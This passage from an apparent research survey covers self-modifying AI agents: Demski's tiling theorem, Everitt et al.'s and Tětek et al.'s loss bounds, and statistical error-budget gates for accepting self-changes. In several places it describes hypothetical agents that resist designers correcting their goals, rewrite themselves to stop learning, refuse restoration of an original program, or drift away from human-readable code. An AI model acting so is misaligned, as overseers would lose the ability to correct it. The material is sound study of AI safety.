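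The drawback is that at its millionth moment the agent still acts on the prior it had at its first, including that prior's mistakes. Demski's essay *Coherent Care* (2026) counts the need for a prior against UDT, and asks which mathematical truths a realistic prior should contain. The problem is worse for an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows. Because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, Demski and colleagues doubt that such an agent should keep the commitments it would have made on its first day.

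Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to act on later information unless it has a good reason not to. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should pay when it estimates the chance of heads to be below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay, as if the coin were fair. Demski and colleagues can't yet say how to get the same behaviour from an agent whose information consists of its own unfinished calculations.

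The theorem also compares only one changed response at a time. Suppose the agent now has to press a button three times, for $10 if all three presses are green and $5 if all three are red, and it is nearly sure that it will press red each time. Changing one or two presses to green gains nothing, so the assumptions about pairs of responses can all hold, and the agent sees no gain in any single modification. But a rewrite that changed all three presses would double its money, and replacing an agent's way of reasoning changes far more than three responses.

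Demski and colleagues expect that the assumption of limited self-modification can be weakened a good deal, but not removed for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether it is good to change itself permanently, either by altering infinitely many responses or by starting an infinite chain of modifications, because it will never have seen all the consequences. This obstacle is less absolute for a finite chain.

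Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so the agent may still make a modification that is exactly as good as the best ordinary act. Over many such modifications, the agent could lose any habit that doesn't affect its utility, such as writing code that humans can read, without ever making a choice it considers bad.

Fairness is also harder to satisfy than it sounds. A lender may want a commitment that the borrower can't fake, but in the model every self-modification can be faked perfectly. A commenter on the forum post *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* thought that updateless agents probably wouldn't preserve themselves, because the agent at the first moment is making a different decision from its later self. Suppose you and a twin who thinks as you do will each decide tomorrow whether to cooperate. Choosing tomorrow to cooperate is evidence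 that your twin will too. Forcing yourself today to cooperate tomorrow may be evidence only about what your twin does today. Fine-grained fairness requires both ways of cooperating to be worth the same.

The model also treats every modification as certain to work, so it has no per-step error. Demski revisited this assumption in a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. According to the *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), the agent in that paper believes every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

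### Why not proof?

In comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a late-2024 post inviting people to work on tiling, Demski, the first author, had already written that he had lost interest in the proof-based approach. Probabilistic results seemed to him strong enough and needed "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought expected utility better described how agents behave. He would rather prove that a whole system is safe, and that its safety tiles, than have the system prove that each action is safe. The proof would rest on assumptions that are as reasonable as possible, and he would then check what happens when they aren't precisely true. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

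The person Demski was answering had asked whether researchers could sidestep the obstacle by keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed while the rest of the system became very capable, which might make it easier to find probabilistic guarantees about what the system ends up doing. Demski was more pessimistic, because if nobody knows what algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. He also thought that interesting learning systems would converge too slowly for a guarantee about the end result to be enough.

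Another commenter suggested taking a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly, altering its code slightly so that it plays a little worse, and giving it the ability to modify itself. If it can reason well enough, it should change itself back into the original program. Researchers could then make the alteration larger and repeat the test. This would measure repair, which the theorems don't cover because their agents have no flaws to fix.

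### Allowing the agent a small error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an attempt at the kind of check Demski described. It is an unreviewed working note, undated but later than September 2025. It appears on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who gives only a first name there. In the note, ε is an amount of utility on a scale from 0 to 1, not a chance of failure.

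Ed lets the agent undervalue "whatever later response the best pair contains" by up to ε. Only step 4 of the proof relies on faith in joint argmax, and the other steps cannot magnify an error, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary act by at most ε. Errors in action coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its own rule add to this bound. If all three errors are 0.01, the bound is 0.03.

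This bound applies to one decision about one changed response. "Additive" here describes how an error passes through the steps of a proof, not how errors combine when an agent modifies itself repeatedly.

Ed then asks whether the error shrinks as the agent learns, using Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's (2023) theory of learning agents. The agent faces the same choice repeatedly and estimates how much each pair of responses is worth. If a pair reliably yields more than the agent has been getting, the agent eventually switches to it. Under the note's conditions, the average shortfall from the best pair tends to zero, and so does the average temptation to self-modify.

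One of these conditions is that the agent's present act reveals nothing about its later response. Ed gives an example of what can go wrong without it. One act is worth 0.9 if the later response is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better in both cases. But if the first act goes with the bad response and the second with the good one, the first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.8.

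Ed can drop this condition if the agent commits to trying every pair forever, though less and less often. The agent can do this without rewiring itself because, by fairness, it can pretend to rewire itself and then make the changed response by choice. However, some responses can't be undone either, and an agent that tries everything will eventually try those. The proof also assumes that the average reward of each pair stays the same over time, which is a strong assumption for a chain of successors.

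### A vanishing average and a growing total

Suppose the error at round t is 1/√t. After 10,000 rounds, the average error is about 0.02 and still falling towards zero, but the errors add up to about 200. The table compares this with errors that shrink faster.

| Error at round t | Average over 10,000 rounds | Total over 10,000 rounds | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | 0.02 | 198.5 | Grows without limit |
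| 1/t | 0.001 | 9.8 | Grows without limit |
| 1/t² | 0.00016 | 1.64 | Never reaches 1.65 |

The average tends to zero in every row, so we can't use a theorem about the average to determine which row applies. A fixed error budget requires the total to stay bounded, which happens only in the last row.

The first row should be good enough for an agent that plays the same game 10,000 times. It loses 200 of a possible 10,000 points, and a bad round doesn't make the next one worse. In a chain of successors, a loss can carry forward. Suppose the chance of permanently losing the original goal at step t, given that it has survived until then, is 0.01/√t. The average chance per step approaches zero, but the probability that the goal survives is about 14 per cent after 10,000 steps and about two in a billion after a million. That probability falls more slowly than it would under geometric decay, but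 it still approaches zero.

The average error can tend to zero even if the individual errors don't shrink. Suppose an agent makes an error of the largest possible size in every round whose number is a perfect square, and no errors in other rounds. It makes 100 errors in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million, so the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If the best pair is better than every other pair by some fixed margin, Ed shows that the proportion of rounds with a worse choice tends to zero. The agent in this example also meets that standard. But if one of its errors is accepting a modification that destroys its goal, later rounds won't correct it.

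The rounds in the note are stages in one agent's learning, not generations of successors, and the agent values both itself and its modified version with the same estimates. Ed leaves open what happens when a successor has its own logical inductor. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a related project on when one inductor should trust another, where one represents human progress in science and philosophy and the other represents AI progress. If a predecessor and its successor have separate estimates, the predecessor has to evaluate choices made by a standard it doesn't share, and some of them will look like mistakes.

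## Agents that choose imperfectly: a proved exponential loss

Ed's bound limits how tempting one modification can look, but not how much a slightly flawed agent might lose if it could repeatedly rewrite all of itself, with every version free to choose the next. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled an agent with this freedom and proved that a perfectly rational one loses nothing by it. Later researchers made the agent slightly imperfect and found that, with one type of imperfection, the possible loss grows exponentially until the agent could lose everything.

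### A perfect agent that may rewrite itself

At each step in the model, the agent acts and then perceives the environment's response. In each act, the agent does something in the world and names the policy that will choose the next act. It stays as it is while it keeps naming its present policy, but if it names a different policy, it hands over to a successor, which can hand over to another in turn.

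Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent wants the highest expected *discounted* total. Utility one step later counts for γ times as much, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ at 0.99, utility 69 steps away counts for about half as much as utility now. An agent that receives 1 at every step has a total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, the maximum for this γ. In general the maximum is 1/(1 − γ).

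Everitt and colleagues assume that beliefs and utilities are *modification-independent*, meaning that what the agent expects to perceive, and how much it values what happens, depend on what it has done in the world but not on which policies it has used. This assumption excludes environments that punish self-modification, much as fairness did in the previous section.

Even an agent that optimises perfectly can go wrong if it values its future in the wrong way. Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface, and discovers that it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents:

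- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it types the command.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later acts as if its present policy would still be in charge. It sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, and may do either.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees that its modified self will stop trying to win. It doesn't type the command.

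Their main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts chooses acts exactly as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen.

Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse than the first policy after some percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept a positive chance, and after the other percepts the successor can at best equal the first policy, which is already optimal. Naming this successor therefore has a lower expected value than naming the first policy again, so an agent that always picks the best act won't name it. The agent at step 2 is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to the policy it names for step 3 and to every later step.

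This is the induction from the first section, and it works because each step is certain. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that some optimal agent never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal realistic agents, including one that replaces its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

The certainty comes from assuming that the agent knows the value of every policy it could name, including what that policy would do in each situation, so the model sets aside the Vingean principle. The theorem also implies that the agent keeps its original utility function, including any faults in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its goal. If it is supposed to learn its goal from experience, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

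The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own acts lead to. A later policy may behave terribly after an act that the agent would never choose. This does no harm as long as the agent never errs, but an agent that occasionally errs could end up in those situations.

### Four ways to fall short

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but gave the agent one of four imperfections. It may make choices that fall short of the best by up to ε in total discounted utility. It may have a utility function that is off by up to ε at each step. It may have a model of the world in which the probability of any event at the next step is off by up to ε. Or it may discount the future more heavily than its designers would want. In the last three cases, it still chooses perfectly according to its own goals and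 beliefs.

They then ask how much future utility the agent may lose at step t, given the situation it has reached. They do not discount this loss for the t − 1 steps that have already passed. The table gives their upper bounds for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss at step t | Example, as a share of the attainable value | Grows with t? |
|---|---|---|---|
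| Choices within ε of the best | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | With ε = 1: 1% at step 1, 100% from step 460 | Yes |
| Utility off by ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | With ε = 0.01: 2% | No |
| Probabilities off by ε per step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | With ε = 0.01: 99.5% | No |
| Discount factor too low | (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), approximately | With a correct factor γ* of 0.999: 87% | No |

In the last row, k is the number of steps after which the agent counts utility at half its value, here 69.

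The three limits that stay constant do so for the same reason. An agent that chooses perfectly by mistaken goals or beliefs meets the conditions of the 2016 theorem for those goals and beliefs, so every successor it names is optimal by the same mistaken standard. The original mistake still causes a loss, but no successor adds to it, and the agent would lose just as much if it couldn't modify itself.

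The worst cases behind these limits are simple. For an error in goals, suppose one act is really worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It may then take the worse act every time, losing 2 per cent of the attainable value. If the errors are random instead, Tětek and colleagues show that the expected loss can still be a quarter as large. For an error in discounting, suppose the agent can have either 69 good steps followed by nothing, or 69 empty steps followed by good ones for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two are worth about the same. With a factor of 0.999, the second is worth about 933 and the first about 67.

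The third row shows that a constant loss can be very large. Suppose utility is 1 at every step until an accident happens, and 0 afterwards. A careless act causes the accident 2 per cent of the time, and a careful act never does. The agent believes that both carry a 1 per cent risk, so it may be careless at every step. Its true expected utility is then about 34 out of a possible 100.

The multiplication from the first section applies here too. The chance that the accident hasn't happened after t careless steps is 0.98^t, or 13 per cent after 100 steps, and the proof of the third limit contains the term 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Yet Tětek and colleagues correctly classify this agent as one that doesn't deteriorate. Once the accident has happened, no act can gain any utility, so the agent loses none through its choices. Their measure covers how well an agent uses its current situation, but not how much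 its earlier mistakes have worsened that situation. Someone who wants a chain of successors to preserve a thing that can break only once would need to count both.

### From one per cent to everything

Now take the agent with imperfect choices, a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 1, which is 1 per cent of the attainable 100. The ε is a single allowance of utility, not a chance of failure at each step. The loss grows as follows:

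1. At step 1, the agent accepts any plan whose value is within 1 of the best plan's.
2. Seen from step 1, a loss that begins at step t counts for only 0.99^(t−1) of its size.
3. A plan that loses an amount L at step t is therefore acceptable if 0.99^(t−1) × L is no more than 1.
4. So L can be as large as 1/0.99^(t−1), which grows by about 1 per cent with every step and doubles every 69 steps.

This limit on L is 2.7 per cent of the attainable value at step 101, 7.5 per cent at step 201, 20 per cent at step 301 and 56 per cent at step 401. It reaches 100 per cent at t = 459.2, so after step 459 all the remaining value may be lost.

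Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come almost exactly this close to the limit. At each step, the agent can work, which is worth 1, or idle, which is worth 0. The first 459 policies work, each naming the next as its successor, and every policy from the 460th onwards idles. Seen from step 1, the utility lost from step 460 onwards is 0.99^459 × 100, or about 0.99, which is within the allowance. Seen from step 460, the agent loses all the utility it could still have had.

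The agent works at every step until it stops abruptly. At step 401 it has not yet missed a step of work, but by the paper's measure it has already lost about 55 per cent of its future value. The loss grows along a smooth exponential curve because the measure discounts future steps, so the stop counts for more as it gets closer.

The agent can also stay within its allowance while risking a large loss in a rare event. Suppose a signal has a 1 per cent chance of appearing at the first step, and the agent installs a successor that idles for ever if the signal appeared and otherwise works for ever. At step 1, the expected loss is 1 per cent of 99, again just inside the allowance. If the signal appears, all value is gone by step 2. The theorem therefore limits the average loss over all possible histories, and guarantees little about any single one.

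### How this differs from multiplying doubts

The number 0.99^459, about 1 per cent, appears both here and in the first section, but 0.99 has a different meaning in each. In the first section it was the chance that a link holds, so a chain with a per-step error of 1 per cent had about a 1 per cent chance of surviving 459 steps. Here it is the weight that the agent gives to the next step. The working-and-idling agent involves no chance, and each of its policies does exactly what its predecessor expects.

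Reducing ε also helps less than in the multiplication argument, where a tenth of the ε allows about ten times as many steps. In the 2020 theorem, reducing the allowance from 1 per cent of the attainable value to 0.1 per cent delays the possible total loss by only 229 steps, and an allowance of one in a million still permits total loss after 1,375 steps. The delays are short because the weight of the future shrinks exponentially with each step, so it soon falls below even a very small allowance.

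Greater patience delays total loss much longer. With a discount factor of 0.999 and an allowance of 1 per cent of the attainable value, total loss becomes possible only after about 4,600 steps. But patience makes other mistakes more harmful. If the agent's probabilities are off by 0.0001, increasing the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the limit on the resulting loss from 2 per cent of the attainable value to 18 per cent. Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent with all four imperfections, for which the limits add. They note that adjusting the agent's discount rate can sometimes improve the combined guarantee.

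The loss depends on how much time passes before it arrives, not on the number of modifications. An agent could rewrite itself once, at step 1, into a program that works for 458 steps and then idles for ever, and the loss would be the same. One approval is enough to cause the loss here, whereas the multiplication argument needs many approvals that each carry some risk.

The theorem also describes the worst agent that meets its conditions, and another agent with the same ε might work for ever. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge this and defend worst-case analysis because they want formal guarantees for powerful systems. They examine random errors in goals and beliefs, but leave random errors of choice for future work. An agent whose errors of choice were small and unrelated to the time step would have no tendency to delay all its waste until step 460.

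### Who checks the successor's choices?

The result depends heavily on when the tolerance applies. The theorem requires the agent to be within ε of the best plan only at the first step. In the example, the second policy is already outside the tolerance. At step 2, the loss from the coming idleness is 0.99^458 × 100, slightly more than the tolerance of 1, so an agent that applied the same standard again would reject the plan. If every policy in the chain had to be within ε of the best when its own turn came, no policy could lose more than ε at any step.

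Game theorists also distinguish these two standards. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, require a player's actions after every history to be within ε of the best response, measured when the player could deviate. They present this as a stricter version of Roy Radner's earlier standard, which measures the shortfall in advance.

Under the looser standard, even an agent that can't modify itself can eventually stop working. A fixed program with a clock can work for 459 steps and then idle, and it too is within the allowance at step 1. Tětek and colleagues state that an imperfect agent without self-modification keeps its original guarantee at every step. That holds only if the agent meets the tolerance in every situation, but the theorem as worded requires this only at the start.

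Some of their contrast survives this objection. Suppose an agent runs a fixed procedure that compares its options at every step and never errs by more than 1. If it can't change the procedure, it will still be comparing options at step 460 and will see that idling loses 100. If it can, it may replace the procedure at step 1 with one that makes no comparisons, because discounting makes the resulting harm look small. An agent within ε of the best plan can choose successors that won't be within ε when their turn comes, so the tolerance doesn't tile. The quantilizer in the first section had a similar weakness.

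The exponential loss therefore needs both a successor that escapes the standard its predecessor met and a predecessor that gives little weight to the time when this will matter. In slides with the same title as the paper, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021) blame the second, calling exponential discounting "the culprit". Without discounting, over a run of fixed length, the argument in the numbered steps gives a loss of at most ε at any time.

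### Assumptions open to dispute

The agent in the example has lost less than 1 out of 100 by its own valuation. Tětek and colleagues accept that the deterioration needn't worry anyone who really discounts this way. It becomes serious when designers care about the distant future and use a discount factor only because long-range planning takes too much computation. The agent and its designers then value outcomes differently from the start, and the theorem describes how much damage that difference can do once the agent can rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues defend exponential discounting as the only form that depends purely on the delay and keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time.

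A limit on how far ahead an agent looks can cause similar trouble, even without discounting. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a chain of accepted updates, each of which raises the score the approver can compute with a limited test but lowers the true score.

The model also assumes that an agent can turn itself into any other program in one step, which no real program can do. The proof that losses can't exceed the limit still holds for less capable agents, but the example of an agent that reaches the limit may not. Tětek and colleagues reply that limited self-modification, used over a long time, may come close to unlimited self-modification. They also admit that it isn't clear what should count as self-modification when an agent is part of the world it acts on.

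Another option is to drop modification-independence and make the agent dislike changing itself. Everitt and colleagues thought a perfect agent needed no such penalty, and that one might block useful changes such as faster code. An imperfect agent has more use for a penalty, but discounting weakens that too. For an agent with an allowance of 1, a penalty of 2 is enough to rule out a modification at step 1. But the same penalty at step 71, discounted back to step 1, is less than 1, so it could fall within the allowance.

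The agent in the model does not explicitly know that it chooses imperfectly. Tětek and colleagues doubt that warning it would necessarily make it more reluctant to modify itself, because its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors. They suggest studying agents that can reason about their own limits more precisely than about the rest of the world.

Finally, nobody in the model can correct the agent, which matters because the original program remains good. In the example, somebody who kept a copy and restored it at step 460 would recover about 99 per cent of the attainable value. Tětek and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the original policy is still within ε of the best, restoring it loses at most ε and may gain far more. The agent might resist this, since a successor that chooses to idle has no reason to restore the working program.

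## Giving each change a smaller share of a fixed error budget

The agent with imperfect choices had one allowance, which applied only at step 1, so its later policies could do worse. A designer can instead fix the total probability of failure for the whole chain, say at 5 per cent, and give each modification a share of it. The shares shrink quickly enough that they never add up to more than the total. This total is the *error budget*, and the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed modification is the *gate*.

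### When an infinite chain can survive

If each of the per-step errors ε1, ε2, ε3 and so on from the first section is below 1, an endless chain has a positive chance of surviving exactly when their sum is finite.

If the sum is infinite, the survival probability goes to zero. For any number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x), so the survival probability after n steps is at most e^−(ε1 + … + εn), and the sum in the exponent grows without limit.

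Now suppose the sum is finite. Multiplying (1 − a) by (1 − b) gives 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Repeating this shows that the chance of passing any stretch of the chain is at least 1 minus the sum of the errors in that stretch. Because the whole sum is finite, the errors after some step N add up to less than a half. The chain has a positive chance of passing the first N steps, since no error equals 1, and then at least an even chance of passing all the others.

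The lower limit, 1 minus the sum, is the union bound from the section on Armstrong. It doesn't require the steps to be independent. If one hidden defect makes several steps fail together, the sum counts that defect several times, so the limit is lower than it needs to be but still valid.

The probability that a chain survives can fall toward zero even if the errors, or their average, shrink toward zero. If the errors are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving n changes is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(n + 1). If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability never falls below 1/2.

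Infinitely many factors, all below 1, can have a product above zero. In the comments on Armstrong's 2013 post, a reader tried to prove that they can't. If such a product existed, the reader argued, the factors left after dropping enough of the early ones would have a product close to 1. But that product can't be closer to 1 than its own first factor, which leaves a gap. The reader treated this gap as fixed, but it shrinks as more factors are dropped. Others answered with counterexamples, such as the factors e^(−1/2^n), whose product from n = 0 onwards is e^(−2), or about 0.14. The reader conceded that the argument showed only that the product can't equal 1, and that it can stay above any chosen level below 1. The reader then concluded that Löb's theorem holds for a system that treats such a level as proof. Armstrong's 0 = 1 example contradicts this conclusion.

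### What a 5 per cent budget costs

One way to divide the 5% budget is to give step k a share of 5% × 6/(π²k²). The shares add up to exactly 5%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

Suppose each trial of a candidate produces a score between 0 and 1, and the current version's true average is known. The gate accepts a candidate only if its average over n fresh trials is higher by at least a margin m, here 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average of n independent scores exceeds the true average by m or more is at most e^(−2nm²). Running ln(1/α)/(2m²) trials is therefore enough to keep the chance of wrongly accepting a candidate within its share α of the error budget. The last column of the table is for a gate that has to estimate the current version's average too, and so runs both versions on each trial. The difference between two scores can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, twice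 the range of a single score, which quadruples the number of trials.

| Step | Share of the budget | Trials, known average | Trials, both versions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 100 | 4,400 | 17,500 |
| 10 | 3 in 10,000 | 10,100 | 40,500 |
| 100 | 3 in a million | 15,900 | 63,500 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 million | 21,600 | 86,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 100 trillion | 38,900 | 155,600 |

The share at step 1,000 is a million times smaller than at step 1, but the test needs only five times as many trials. Each extra trial reduces the limit on the chance of a misleading average by the same factor, so about 2,900 more trials always make that limit ten times smaller. Increasing precision takes many more trials than increasing confidence, because halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples the number of trials.

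By the first section's calculation, a tester needs about 300 billion trials to rule out a failure rate above 10^-11. The tests here need far fewer trials because the tiny probability is the chance that a test misleads the gate about an average, not the rate at which the successor fails. A successor that abandons its goal on one occasion in a million would barely lower its average score and could pass every test in the table.

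More trials also can't reduce a risk that the trials don't measure. Suppose every modification carries a one-in-a-million chance that the trials fail to resemble the successor's later work. The sum of these chances grows without limit as the chain gets longer, and the survival probability halves about every 693,000 steps, however the designer divides the budget.

### Gates that keep a budget

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, built a gate of this kind. They started from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for complex learning systems, so Wu and colleagues use a statistical test instead. Their procedure has four steps:

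1. The agent proposes changes, and may screen them on separate development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version and the scoring rule.
3. It reserves the next share of the budget before seeing any new results. The share is gone even if the test fails.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh trials and installs the candidate only if it passes.

The main version of the test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the candidate in every trial. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are fair or worse, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, the attempt's share of the error budget. Because this limit covers the whole game, the gate can look at the results at any time and stop as soon as the gambler reaches that amount. One schedule gives attempt k a share of 5%/[k(k + 1)], so the gambler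 must reach $40 on the first attempt, which has a share of 2.5%, and about $20 million on the thousandth.

The probability that the agent ever installs a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5 per cent, by the union bound. This holds however the attempts depend on one another, as long as each test's chance of error, given everything that happened before it, stays within its share. If the scoring rule stays the same, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the true average score never falls, even in an endless chain.

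The agent may not rewrite its gate, which consists of the evaluator, the controls on access to test data and the error budget accounts. Changing any of these requires a separate argument. The agent can freely modify the rest of itself, like Weaver's machine, which may edit only parts of its own code.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the precision of a numerical integration method, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it adopted any change that passed a quick screening of eight trials, 76.5 per cent of the runs adopted at least one change for the worse. With the budgeted gate, no run did, and the program ended up solving 77.7 per cent of its tasks, against 75.8 per cent with screening alone. The budgeted gate used about nine times as many evaluations as screening alone. A simpler gate that allowed a 5 per cent error rate in every test also adopted no changes for the worse,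 and it scored slightly higher than the budgeted gate with fewer evaluations.

The budget did reduce errors in simulations with noisier results, where 0.15 to 0.2 per cent of runs adopted a non-improving change, compared with 3.4 to 4 per cent under the simpler gate. Nearly all of the simpler gate's extra errors were changes that made no difference. But the budgeted gate also rejected more useful changes, so it ended with a lower score in all four settings.

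Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on an image classifier. It accepted a first change, which raised accuracy by 12 points in 25,000 comparisons, and rejected a second that had looked better by 0.4 points in development. They present this only as a demonstration that the procedure works, since two attempts can't show how often it errs over a long chain. They also withdrew support for some of their earlier results because the statistical bounds they had plotted didn't justify accepting the changes.

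Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this gate in a larger system. The language model never changes. The agent can change only the surrounding software, such as prompts, tools and step limits, and a small component that picks among strategy instructions. Every decision produces a *certificate*, an audit record that includes how much of the budget the decision used. For changes to the surrounding software, the gate runs both versions on the same tasks, calculates a cautious lower limit on the gain, and subtracts a correction for how the change alters the situations the agent works in. If the result is too low, the gate keeps the old version.

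The share for step k is proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)). With a 5 per cent budget, it starts at about 3 per cent, as in the table, but by step 1,000 it is about ten times larger than the table's share. At that step, the Hoeffding test would need about 18,700 trials instead of the table's 21,600.

Sengupta offers a weaker guarantee than Wu and colleagues. The statistical components come from published theorems, but there is no proof that they remain valid together when the agent proposes its own changes and each change affects the later tests. The gate may also refuse every change indefinitely. In tests on 52 software-repair tasks, the system's mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. These were single runs that left out the gate for software changes because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence about the error budget.

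### How much useful change gets through

A gate that rejects everything never makes a wrong acceptance, so we also need to know how often it accepts good changes. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a candidate that wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with the current version, using a test limited to 512 comparisons. With a 5 per cent error allowance, their test accepts the candidate 29 per cent of the time. At the tenth attempt under the shrinking schedule, that falls to less than 5 per cent, and no test given the same share of the error budget could accept the candidate more than 15 per cent of the time.

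Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found the same problem in practice. They let language-model agents revise their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds on question-answering and programming tasks, using 200 examples to decide which revisions to keep. They tried two versions of the gate from Wu and colleagues. Across all runs, one version accepted no changes and the other accepted three. The arithmetic behind our table suggests why. Even a test that uses all 200 examples requires an apparent gain of 19 points at the first step and 32 points at the thirtieth.

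A chain with a fixed number of trials per test must eventually stop improving, though it stops safely, like the tower of theories. Suppose each test has 20 trials that a candidate can only win or lose, and a worthless candidate wins half of them on average. Its chance of winning all 20 is about one in a million. From step 179 onwards, each step's share of the error budget in our schedule is smaller than this, so even a perfect record isn't enough for a change to be accepted. Wu and colleagues prove a more general version: if each test can provide only a limited amount of evidence and the shares have a finite sum, the agent will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. With 512 trials per test, a chain would take too many steps to reach this limit for it to matter.

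Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that classify proposals as safe or unsafe when the two kinds partly look alike. He proves that if the kth change's share of the error budget shrinks like 1/k², or like 1/kᵖ for any p > 1, no such gate can keep total risk finite while the total of useful acceptances grows without limit. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) calls these two conditions bounded risk and unbounded utility. Slower schedules such as 1/(k ln² k), which resembles Sengupta's, may escape this result, but every schedule with a finite sum still caps useful acceptances over any fixed number of steps.

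Suppose the gate takes one measurement of each proposal, useful proposals score one standard deviation higher on average than harmful ones, and the error budget is 5 per cent. Even if every proposal is useful, the gate can accept on average at most about two of the first 1,000 and about eight of the first million. More trials of each proposal separate useful proposals from harmful ones better, so the tests in our table avoid this ceiling by running more trials as the shares shrink.

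Gao and colleagues relaxed the guarantee. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected *proportion* of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, and they set the limit at 30 per cent in their tests. Each acceptance increases the error the gate may allow in later tests, so a successful agent doesn't use up its error budget. Across six combinations of tasks and models, 2.8 per cent of the changes that TRUST accepted were not improvements, compared with 45.6 per cent for a gate that accepted any change with a higher score on the examples. Yet the final gains were close, at 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the other gate, which improved quickly at first but lost ground in later rounds.

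Limiting the proportion of accepted changes that are bad works for losses that a later change can repair, but not for a property that the agent can't regain once lost. Even one bad change among a hundred accepted ones may end the chain.

TRUST also counts a change as unacceptable only if it lowers the true score by at least 10 points. Ten changes that each lower the score by 9 points would take it from 90 to zero without breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues cite research on approving updates to medical software, where such drift is called bio-creep. It didn't appear in the 30 rounds that Gao and colleagues ran. TRUST's largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points across settings, compared with 5 points for the careless gate.

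TRUST reuses the same examples from round to round, although the agent learns from earlier results. Gao and colleagues correct for this with a number they can't yet estimate from data. Wu and colleagues draw a new random sample from a fixed pool for every test, so their certificate covers performance only on that pool.

According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), general guarantees about learning from data still hold after self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the range of patterns the agent's possible later versions can fit. The paper proposes a gate for self-modifications that enforces such a limit and also requires a minimum gain on held-out data.

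### Correct approvals that make things worse

A gate with a small chance of error at each step is a randomised procedure. Moser and colleagues show that when candidates can be arbitrary programs and the true score depends on everything they might do, such a gate is still subject to the limits on procedures that must always be right.

No gate without randomness can always reach a decision, accept every true improvement and accept nothing else. Somebody could write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, fails if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate would be wrong either way. A gate that flips coins, always finishes and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time can't exist either. Because it always finishes, it can follow only finitely many sequences of flips. Another program could work through them all, calculate the chance of acceptance, and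 accept if this is at least a half. That program would be an errorless gate without randomness, which the first argument rules out.

This doesn't contradict the result of Wu and colleagues, because their gate may reject good candidates and its guarantee concerns an average score that it can sample. Moser and colleagues also recover a guarantee by giving each candidate a time limit and considering only a fixed number of candidates. A candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself then exceeds its time limit and fails, but the guarantee covers only the time-limited score.

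Their chain of updates, mentioned in the previous section, shows how much this can matter. Here is a version with ten tasks:

1. The original agent solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the gate's time limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10.
2. The first update solves one task quickly and gives up on another. The measured score is 1 and the true score is 9.
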